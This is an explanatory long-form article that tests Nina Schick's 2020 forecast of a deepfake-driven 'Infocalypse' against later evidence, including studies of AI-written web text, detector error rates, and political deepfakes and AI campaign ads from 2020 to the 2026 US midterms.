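# Nina Schick's 2020 forecast of a deepfake-driven "Infocalypse"

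## What Schick's book predicted

Nina Schick, a political adviser and commentator who writes about how new technology affects politics, published a short book about deepfakes in August 2020. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings and videos, made with artificial intelligence (AI), in which people do or say things they never did or said. The book appeared in Britain as *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* and in the United States as *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Schick warned that the technology would make an already bad information environment much worse. She predicted that it would give fraudsters, abusers and hostile governments a new tool, and that in time it would leave people unsure whether to believe any recording. She was writing more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could produce text or pictures. Much of her forecast can now be compared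 with events.

Schick came to the subject from information warfare. In *deep fakes*, the book's German translation, Schick (2020) traces her interest to 2014, when she worked at a Westminster think tank on the European Union's response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. She recalls arguing with a former adviser to Boris Yeltsin who denied that Russia was at war, which left the two with no common facts to debate. She later worked on the Brexit referendum and on Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign, which hackers attacked two days before the vote. In 2018 she advised Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who was gathering a group of politicians, including Joe Biden, to protect elections from foreign interference. In Faculty's *Deepfakes Q&A with Nina Schick part 1* (2021), she says that Faculty, an AI company, pointed deepfakes out to her at the end of 2017.

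Schick wrote the book quickly, starting in February 2020 after the publisher asked whether she could finish it in six weeks, according to Business Insider's *This political consultant wrote a book on deepfakes* (2020).

### How people made deepfakes in 2020

The maker of a deepfake trained software on recordings of the target. A face swap puts one person's face onto someone else's body in existing footage, while facial reenactment keeps the target's face but gives it another person's expressions. The face-swap programs that spread after 2017 mostly relied on autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a compact code and then rebuild it. The maker trained one shared encoder on both faces and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learned what the faces had in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder learned to draw one person. Running footage of Alice through the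 encoder and then Bob's decoder produced Bob's face with Alice's expressions.

Schick gives more attention to another design, the generative adversarial network, which the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart from real photographs. Whenever the discriminator detects a fake, the generator adjusts to make the next one harder to detect. The discriminator also adjusts whenever it makes a mistake. After many rounds, the generator can produce photorealistic faces of people who do not exist.

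Voice cloning improved at a similar pace. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick described a 2018 attempt to synthesise Donald Trump's voice. It took hours of recordings, and the result was only "a bit like Trump". Three years later, companies were claiming to need five seconds of audio.

### What she meant by "Infocalypse"

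Aviv Ovadya, an American technologist, coined the word "Infocalypse" in 2016. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) spelled it "infopocalypse" and defined it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He asked which would hurt civilisation more, a public that believed nothing or a public that believed lies. He thought society was heading for this failure but could still avert it by investing heavily in monitoring, better incentives for online platforms and technical systems to prove when and where a video was recorded.

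Schick uses "Infocalypse" to mean the dangerous and untrustworthy information environment in which, she says, most people now live. She credits Ovadya with seeing that it is a developing condition rather than a single event, and she admits that it is hard to say when it began or how far it has spread. Her usage is probably a fairer description of how information environments decay, but it is much harder to test. Observers can check whether a collapse has happened, whereas almost any bad news about the internet will fit a condition that is already under way and getting worse.

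The meaning of "deepfake" is similarly loose. Kirkus Reviews' *Deepfakes* (2020) quotes Schick's English definition, which covers synthetic media (media that AI has wholly or partly generated) only when someone uses it "maliciously as disinformation" or when it circulates as misinformation. Disinformation is false information that people spread on purpose, while people who spread misinformation may believe it. In the German edition, she applies "deepfake" to AI-made media in general, but notes that the field had no agreed definition. The wider definition includes a training video with an AI-generated presenter, so the choice of definition greatly affects any count of deepfakes.

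Schick distinguishes deepfakes from cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, through crude editing or a false caption. The term "cheapfakes" comes from Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019). They were less alarmed than Schick, concluding that successful deception had never needed advanced technology and that deepfakes were not a new threat to democracy.

### The chain of causes

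In the introduction, Schick writes that within a few years anyone with a smartphone will be able to produce Hollywood-quality special effects, almost free and with little skill. (By April 2021 she had moved the date, telling Wiblin and Harris that a YouTuber would match a Hollywood studio "by the end of the decade".) She argues that cheap tools will make fakes common and that improving models will make them convincing.

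Schick predicted that checking would then fall behind, a step she explained most fully in the 2021 interview. Developers of detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made a piece of media, were advertising accuracy of 90% or 95%, but those figures held only for the kinds of fake in the training data. No detector worked on everything in circulation. She expected a permanent contest in which each good detector prompts a better generator, and she thought detection could reduce risk but never eliminate it.

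Schick predicted that some people would believe fakes because of processing fluency, the tendency to accept as true what looks or sounds right. She worried most about people in Africa and India who were about to come online with little experience of manipulated media. The larger effect is on people who are not deceived, because knowing that anyone can fake a video gives them a reason to doubt genuine ones. A guilty person can exploit that doubt by calling real evidence a fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Schick's example was Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican candidate for Congress, who in June 2020 published a 23-page document claiming that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake.

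This last step depends very little on the earlier ones. People only have to know that convincing fakes are possible, so trust could decline even if deepfakes stayed rare and detectors worked well. The best-known early case in the book fits that pattern. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of public view for months when a video of him appeared around the start of 2019. According to Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, soldiers took the video for a fake and a coup attempt followed, but the video was real. Bongo's long absence had already given the soldiers other grounds for suspicion, so the case is weaker evidence about deepfakes than it first appears.

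One case in Belgium did involve a deepfake. In April 2020 the Belgian branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, released an AI-made video of the prime minister, Sophie Wilmès, giving an invented speech that tied the pandemic to the destruction of nature. Schick called the pandemic a "perfect case study" and gave Covid-19 its own chapter, but the chapter's examples are mostly of older kinds of deception. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman shared an article that placed the origin of the virus in America, and Interpol intercepted some 34,000 fake coronavirus products. Neither required AI. Much of the book is similar, with chapters on Russian campaigns, polarisation in the West and false information elsewhere. Only two of its seven chapters have deepfakes in their titles. Schick's evidence that the information environment was failing was therefore good evidence about simpler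 methods, but her prediction that AI would make things much worse was, in 2020, mainly an extrapolation.

### Publicity, caution and reviews

The publishers advertised a simpler and more frightening forecast. The British publisher warned on its page for Schick's *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* (2020) that deepfakes could "swing Presidential elections" and that the world might face "a danger of world-changing proportions". The American publisher predicted in its copy for Schick's *Deepfakes* (2020) that it would "soon be impossible to tell what is real and what isn't".

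Schick was more careful, at least about elections. She told Business Insider in August 2020 that things would get "a lot worse" before they got better, but that politicians would bring the problem under control in a few years. After the US election that November, she wrote an article for MIT Technology Review, which she reposted in 2023 as *Don't Underestimate the Cheapfake*. She concedes in its opening line that deepfakes did not disrupt the election "as many predicted", and adds that cheapfakes "had a banner year". In April 2021 she blamed "hysterical" reporting for the fear that a deepfake would swing an election or start a nuclear war. She said that a sophisticated fake video was still hard to make, and that political liars did not need one while their existing methods worked so well.

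Wiblin asked her whether people were more likely to fall for fakes or to stop believing anything. She said cynicism was her "more prevalent fear", because people can learn to recognise manipulated media, whereas a democracy without agreed facts has no basis for debate. She was cautious only in her claims about people falling for fakes. In the same interview she said the state of the information environment was as important as climate change, and a few months earlier she had told Faculty that deepfakes could become the most harmful tool of visual disinformation ever known.

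Wiblin also raised an objection to the whole chain. In 1900 nobody could prove an event with a video, and people relied on sources they trusted. Perhaps the century of reliable recordings was the exception, and societies can live without them. Schick did not think a return to that state would be harmless. She also did not accept Photoshop as a fair precedent, because AI had changed the scale, the realism and the number of people who could take part. Other specialists had already argued that the danger was smaller. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, rated the risks "somewhat narrower than is frequently portrayed" in a forecast and warned that deepfakes could distract from deeper causes of disinformation. Meneses notes that Nisos, a security company, predicted a year before the 2020 election that deepfakes would not feature widely in disinformation about it.

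Professional reviewers mostly liked Schick's *Deepfakes*. Kirkus Reviews found the argument "well-mounted", and the reviewer for Reaction, a British online magazine, thought the book important and thoroughly depressing, and singled out the chapter on how Western societies were damaging themselves. Ordinary readers were more divided, and several on Goodreads complained that it felt rushed and contained little about deepfakes themselves. Pavol Hardos, who found the book timely and informative on its main subject, made the most useful criticism. He wrote in September 2021 that "lumping several distinct problems into a vague catchphrase" does not help anyone analyse them. His criticism is fair, because a cloned voice in a bank fraud, a sexual image of a schoolgirl and a politician's false denial have different victims and remedies, and one can get much worse while another hardly changes.

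### The claims that evidence can test

The table divides the forecast into specific claims. Some of the most quotable come from the publishers, or from Schick after the book came out. Several of the claims about sex and crime appear in *How You Can End Up in a Porn Without Even Knowing It*, an essay Schick wrote for the Daily Beast when the book was new.

| Subject | Claim | Source and date | What would count against it |
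|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 90% of audiovisual content online will be synthetic by the end of the decade | Interview with Wiblin and Harris, April 2021 | A measured share that stays far below 90% as 2030 approaches |
| Quality and cost | Within a few years any smartphone owner will make Hollywood-grade effects, almost free | Book, 2020 | Convincing video that still takes specialists or a large budget in the mid-2020s |
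| Quality | People will soon be unable to tell real from fake | US publisher's description, 2020 | Tests in which ordinary people reliably spot current fakes |
| Detection | No single detector will work on all synthetic media in circulation | Interview with Wiblin and Harris, April 2021 | A detector that stays accurate on fakes from unfamiliar tools |
| Elections | The corrupt information environment will matter more in the 2020 US election than in 2016; deepfakes will sooner or later appear in elections | Book, 2020 (the 2020 claim as Meneses quotes it) | A smaller role for false information in 2020 than in 2016; later campaigns without deepfakes |
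| Elections | Deepfakes can swing presidential elections | UK publisher's description, 2020 | Many elections with deepfakes and no result that researchers can trace to one |
| Denial and trust | Wrongdoers will dismiss real evidence as fake, and the public will come to doubt authentic media | Book and Daily Beast essay, 2020; interview, 2021 | False cries of "deepfake" that convince few people; steady belief in genuine footage |
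| Fraud | Almost anyone will be able to copy a person's voice or face and use it against them, at next to no cost | Daily Beast essay, 2020 | AI impersonation that remains rare or expensive |
| Sexual imagery | There will be 720,000 deepfake pornographic videos online by 2022, almost all of women | Daily Beast essay, 2020 | A count far below that number, or a large share of male victims |

Schick based the fraud claim on one reported case from 2019, in which criminals apparently cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained what she said was €250,000 from a British energy company. For sexual imagery, she reported an estimate of over 40,000 videos in 2020, a number that experts believed was doubling every six months. At that rate, a starting point of about 45,000 gives her forecasts of 180,000 for the summer of 2021 and 720,000 a year later. The experts had borrowed the idea of steady doubling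 from Moore's law, an observation about computer chips, and she gave no reason why pornography should follow it.

Schick did not name the experts behind either that estimate or the 90% figure. She called the 90% figure a "punchy stat" when she cited it in 2021, but a later biography on the website of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, presents it as a prediction from her 2020 book.

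## The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

The most widely repeated number linked to Schick, 90%, began as an estimate about video. In an article for ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Schick wrote that "some experts" expected 90% of all online video to be synthetic within five to seven years. She apparently wrote it in 2020, so the estimate was for some time between 2025 and 2027. She acknowledged that it might be ambitious, but thought the direction was clear. WARC, a marketing publication, reported that she told a conference at about the same time that she expected synthetic media to be everywhere in "five or six years".

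Her next versions of the claim differed in date and scope. In February 2021 she said that within five to seven years it would be increasingly evident that all the content people engage with was "either wholly or partially generated by AI". In *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, her interviewer, Schaefer (2021), recalled that an expert in Schick's book had expected the change in three to five years. That April she again limited the claim to audiovisual content, telling Wiblin and Harris that "up to" 90% of it would be synthetic by the end of the decade.

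### From Schick to Europol and back

The number became famous through Europol, the European Union's police agency. *Facing reality?* (2022), Europol's report on deepfakes and law enforcement, cites an estimate by "experts" that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Europol had consulted more than 80 law enforcement specialists about future technology, so a reader could easily assume that the estimate came from them. But the footnote cites only Schick's book, without a page number. Europol's wording also covers all online content, including text, which makes the claim much broader than one about video. Schick's original range has 2026 in the middle, so Europol may have taken its date from the book.

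In November 2022 Schick moved her forecast date forward from 2030 to 2026, and a trade magazine cited Europol in support. This was circular, because Europol's only source was Schick. In January 2023 she moved the date forward again, to 2025. ChatGPT had come out between the two statements, which may explain why she became more confident.

Other writers then dropped the remaining qualifications. O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content*, a chapter in a later book, credits the prediction to Europol alone. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports Europol's estimate as 90%, without the "as much as". Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, attributes a prediction of "over 90%" by 2030 to Schick's book, which turns an upper limit into a minimum. The 2030 date also conflicts with Europol's date and with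 Schaefer's memory of three to five years, although all three are attributed to the same book.

Schick's expert may have been Victor Riparbelli, chief executive and co-founder of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated corporate videos, but the connection is unproven. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), Riparbelli recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. The timing fits, and Schick had just praised Synthesia when she gave Wiblin the 90% figure. But Riparbelli's number is different, he was talking about all internet content, and he mentions neither Schick nor her book. Similar figures were also circulating among investors. LDV Capital's *The Metaverse and Visual Tech* (2021) cites "some experts" who expected synthetic content to be nearly 95% of what people view.

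Schick has had a commercial interest in the forecast, whoever the expert behind it was. Her biography on the SAG-AFTRA website lists Synthesia among the companies she advises, along with Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating media. Both businesses benefit if people believe that most content will soon be synthetic. That does not make the forecast wrong, but no version of it included a starting count or a method, so there was never much reason to prefer 90% to 60%.

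### Measurements of AI-written text

Researchers have since measured the AI share of online text, mostly by running detectors on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. In October 2025 Graphite, a search marketing agency, published a count of English-language articles and lists from January 2020 to May 2025. Axios put the sample at 65,000 pages, while the current version of Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* gives 43,000. Graphite ran a detector called Surfer on each article in 500-word chunks and counted the article as AI-generated if more than half of it appeared to be. AI articles made up 39% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release. They overtook human-written ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly level. Çelebi (2025), a news report in *Graphite*, gave the AI share as 52%.

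Graphite repeated the study in 2026 with 55,400 articles and the average of three detectors. The new version, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, shows an AI share of 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. In *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Axios took the plateau as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened, at least not yet. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped adding AI articles because these did badly in search results, but this is a hypothesis from a company that sells advice about search.

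Both samples include only pages that have a publication date and code labeling them as articles. Publishers add that code mainly for search engines, so the samples probably include many marketing blogs and leave out most shops, forums and small business sites.

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, sampled 10,000 English-language pages of every kind and age from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The overall share is lower because the web is full of older pages that no chatbot could have written. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code and, as Pew notes in its methodology, those pages are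 not a random subset.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive, the Internet Archive, and also estimated that 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The match with Pew's figure may be partly luck, since the paper's last sample was from May 2025, whereas Pew's dated pages run from the end of 2022 to July 2026. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, Pangram.

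*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, covers every language and analyses 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, it estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Date | AI share |
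|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, at least half AI-written | January to March 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
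| Visokay and colleagues | All pages only in English, with some AI-generated or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, with some AI-generated or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |

Europol's version of the forecast and the version with the 2025 deadline were therefore both badly wrong about text. Even among new articles, where AI writing is most common, the AI-written share is a little over half of what was forecast.

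The share's future path is less clear. Graphite's plateau suggests a ceiling near 50%, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth across the whole web had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. The share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because AI articles keep accumulating, but that does not explain why the rise got faster. It probably did so because AI writing has been spreading to pages that Graphite does not count. Almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least connected sites, including those of hair salons, roofing contractors and dog walkers. At 8.1 points a year, the share of all pages would reach about 60% by the end of 2030, and 90% only in late 2034.

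### Correcting for detector errors

All of these estimates depend on detectors, which make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human writing as AI, at a false positive rate *p*, and they miss some AI writing, at a false negative rate *n*. If *t* is the true AI share, the observed share *o* is made up of the AI articles that the detector catches and the human articles that it wrongly flags:

*o* = *t*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *t*)*p*

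Solving for the true share gives:

*t* = (*o* − *p*) / (1 − *n* − *p*)

Graphite measured both error rates for its first study. Surfer flagged 4.2% of 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which must have been written by people, and missed 0.6% of 6,009 articles that Graphite generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Correcting the observed share of 52% for these errors gives a true share of (0.52 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.006 − 0.042) = 0.478 / 0.952, or about 50%.

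The correction is small because the measured error rates are small, but the false negative rate is probably higher on the web than in Graphite's test. Graphite tested Surfer on unedited articles from a single model, whereas articles on the web come from many models, and people have often edited them. A newer model may also write differently from those in a detector's training data, so the detector may miss more of its articles. In Graphite's second study, the detector Copyleaks missed 0.4% of articles by GPT-5 but 4.9% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

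The choice of test texts matters even more. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's detector, caught about 90% of the fully AI-generated English text in their test collections, but only 72.5% when they excluded texts from the same dataset as its training material. If Surfer also missed 27.5% of AI articles, Graphite's 52% would mean a true share of 70%. For the true share to be 90%, Surfer would have to miss about 43%. That would be a very high miss rate for English, but Open Pangram missed 64% of the AI-generated test texts in other languages.

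The false positive rate also varies with the type of text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written English test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them rather than the writing.

Errors of this kind make the difference between the two largest studies hard to interpret. Pew's team also used Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a month earlier, but found AI text on 10% of them, compared with 33% for Visokay's team. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but that explains little of the gap. With a miss rate of 27.5% and a false positive rate of about 1%, roughly what Pew saw before ChatGPT, the formula raises 10% only to about 13%. The teams also chose different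 thresholds and extracted the text differently, and Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. It is unclear which of these differences matters most. For now, the AI share of all English-language pages could plausibly be from a tenth to a third.

### Partial use, views and other media

The answer also depends on how much AI content a page must contain to count as synthetic. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, cites a 2025 count by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 74% of 900,000 new pages included some AI content. This is the closest of these counts to 90%, and it arguably fits Schick's phrase "wholly or partially" better than Graphite's does. It is also a weak test, because it treats a page with one paragraph rewritten by AI the same as a page written entirely by AI. The category becomes harder to apply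 as people use AI for outlines, drafts and edits. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that the relationship between human and AI writing was "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy".

Counting pages also overstates how much AI text people see. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI had generated only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central. Someone who followed links at random would therefore see less AI text than the overall 24% suggests. Neither study measured visits, though,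 and Common Crawl cannot show what people read behind paywalls and logins. Axios points out that paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, are increasingly blocking Common Crawl, so the true human share may be higher.

Even if the 90% forecast had been accurate, it would not have shown that the information environment was failing. Europol's report says that most synthetic media serves purposes such as gaming and better services. Dolezal and colleagues found that months with more AI text also had a narrower range of ideas and a more cheerful tone. They found no significant link between AI text and factual errors, although three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed thought they were seeing more false information as AI content spread.

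None of these studies tests Schick's claim about audiovisual content. Dolezal and colleagues, who measured only text, wrote in April 2026 that web-scale studies of other media were "urgently needed". Researchers would first have to decide whether to count video files, minutes or views, and whether an AI voiceover makes a filmed clip synthetic. Riparbelli concedes that the present share is hard to measure, but expects it to approach 95% in the coming years. The trend in text may not show whether he is right. AI articles may have levelled off because search engines did not reward them, as Graphite suggests, whereas Riparbelli expects video platforms to give away AI tools and fill their feeds with the results because the clips keep people watching and sell advertising.

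## Elections, denial and public trust

One well-timed fake could in principle decide a close election, so the political part of Schick's forecast does not depend on how much of the web is synthetic. She predicted that deepfakes would deceive voters and that people who know about deepfakes would stop believing genuine recordings, two predictions that need different evidence.

### From the 2020 election to Slovakia

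American politicians expected the November 2020 election to be the first serious test of deepfakes. Adam Schiff, who chaired a House committee, warned of a "nightmarish" scenario, and Senator Marco Rubio compared the power of a realistic fake video to that of aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Yet Meneses found no malicious political deepfakes in the campaign. The AI-made videos that circulated included jokes, art and two adverts in which imitations of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were ruining their democracy without foreign help.

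Meneses gives the warnings much of the credit for the limited use of deepfakes, because they pushed Facebook and Twitter to act against deceptive synthetic media, prompted laws in California and Texas, and made the public more alert. He also gives a simpler reason, which is that a convincing fake took money and skill and might set off the platforms' filters, while selective editing and plain lies worked just as well. Later events favour the second explanation, because campaigns took up AI once it became cheap, even though states had passed many more laws.

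Schick's prediction for 2020, that false information would matter more than in 2016, has held up better. Donald Trump's claim that the election had been stolen convinced most Republican voters, and his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021 because of it. But nobody needed a deepfake to spread that claim, so these events support her view of the information environment but provide little evidence about AI.

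The first famous wartime deepfake failed. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It spread on Facebook, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte, but the head looked wrong for the body, and Zelensky rejected it in a video of his own the same day. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender, and there is no record of any unit obeying the video.

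The usual example of a deepfake that changed an election comes from Slovakia. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both immediately called it a fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of manipulation. But the recording came out during the legally required silence before the vote, which made it harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 23%, and Progressive Slovakia got 18%.

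Nobody measured how many votes the recording changed. The exit polls, which wrongly put Progressive Slovakia first, are weak evidence that it was decisive, though people who think so often cite them. Voters answer exit polls after voting, so a recording that had changed their votes would have changed their answers too. Smer had also led most polls that year. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik argue that the popular account leaves out Slovakia's low trust in institutions and the politicians who were already spreading false stories.

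Deepfakes may have had a more direct effect in Turkey, where a presidential candidate withdrew in 2023 after an alleged AI-generated sex tape circulated. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the case. However, the claim that the tape was AI-generated is only an allegation, and a candidate would also have reason to call a genuine tape fake.

### The elections of 2024

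According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many people had expected 2024 to bring the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. A week before the American vote in November, CSIS wrote that synthetic content about politicians or other famous people had already circulated widely in most of that year's elections. This confirmed the modest claim in Schick's book that deepfakes would eventually appear in elections.

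The best-known American case was a recorded phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged people to save their vote for November. Between 5,000 and 25,000 people received it two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. Reporters exposed it the next day. Biden won easily, although supporters had to write in his name. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

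In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. For each one, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive and what similar content would have cost without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, for instance, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. The deceptive content in the other cases could have been made cheaply without AI, usually by paying an actor or editor a few hundred dollars. The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, and it probably misses fakes in private messages, so it cannot show how common deepfakes were, but it is better evidence of what people used them for.

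### Ireland and the 2026 midterms

A fake in Ireland in October 2025 came closer to what people had feared. Days before the presidential election, a video imitating a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it from Facebook within hours, and she won with 63% of the vote. The margin makes it implausible that the video affected the result, but the fake would have been more serious in a close race.

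In the United States, the campaigns themselves became major producers of AI-generated content. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in the 2024 elections to $137 million by mid-October 2026 (cited in Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final total as $187 million and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

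Spending on AI ads has grown enormously, but it is modest by the standards of American politics. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising for the two parties' Senate candidates at $463 million in two weeks of the autumn. The AI total also includes many ads that could not fool anyone, because Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes ads that show a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator.

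Other ads did put false words or scenes next to a real person's face. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, went through the main races:

| Race | What the ad faked | Who ran it | Disclosure or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and saying that God was "non-binary" | Republican Ken Paxton's campaign | Talarico called such ads lies |
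| Georgia, Senate | Democrat Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments | A group aligned with Senate Republicans | No disclosure, and Georgia law required none |
| Michigan, Senate | Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards such as "Death to America" | Front Line Action, an outside group | Written and spoken disclosure |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Democrat Josh Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centres | Republican Stacy Garrity's campaign | The fake Shapiro said that AI had made the ad |

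A report covered in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute many of the omissions to differences between state laws. Solender reports that four states banned some political deepfakes and 27 more required disclosure, but no federal law dealt specifically with AI-generated political ads.

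The targets could answer quickly because the ads ran in public. As early as June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that one group's ads skewed Talarico's words and positions. By October, Talarico was running an ad in which he walked past a row of televisions playing the attacks and denied them one by one, and another labelled "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham reports that Democrats more broadly were trying to turn the ads against the party that made them. The published figures show what campaigns spent on AI ads, but not how many votes the ads changed.

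### Why older methods still compete

Experiments suggest that video has less of an advantage over other lies than Schick assumed. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested 5,750 Americans using invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented in forms such as a deepfake video, an audio recording and a text headline. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake credible, but the text and audio were just as credible. This counts against the idea that people believe a video because it looks real. Each participant saw only one item and knew they were in a study, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a fake circulates among friends for weeks.

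Deepfakes can still change opinions. Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a fake video of a Christian Democrat making a joke that could offend Christians. Those participants thought less of the politician, but not of his party. The sample was small, however, and thinking less of a politician is far from changing one's vote.

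Schick's point that good fakes were hard to make no longer applies. By late 2024, half an hour of audio in a chosen person's voice cost less than $10, according to CSIS. Two years later, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that leading AI models would still make fake election images, as Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

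Her other explanation for the scarcity of political deepfakes, that older disinformation was already "devastatingly effective", still holds for outright deception. CSIS argues that criminals adopted AI quickly for financial fraud because it gave them a large advantage, whereas people spreading false stories gained less because they could already edit or miscaption real videos. AI has also made some older methods easier, such as planting false articles. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets.

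Her explanation does not cover the boom in campaign ads. Paxton's team needed a memorable picture of something viewers might already suspect about Talarico, and it used AI to make one without a film crew. Viewers did not have to believe that he had really defaced a Bible. A cartoon works in a similar way, although it is harder to mistake for a recording.

### Denying real evidence

The second prediction concerns genuine recordings, and Schick's main example was Winnie Heartstrong, the congressional candidate who called the video of George Floyd's death a deepfake. Heartstrong claimed that Floyd had died in 2016, that someone had used AI to put his face on a former basketball player's body, and that the policeman in the video was a former game-show host. Schick told Wiblin and Harris that she had expected somebody to question such a video eventually, but was surprised that it happened so soon.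 She also admitted that the campaign had little impact and that she had found it only because she was looking for something like it, so the case shows that people will make false denials but not that the denials work. She expected more people to believe such a claim by 2024 or 2028.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested that in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video of it. In some versions the politician then falsely called the story misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by accusing opponents of a smear. In others the politician apologised or said nothing.

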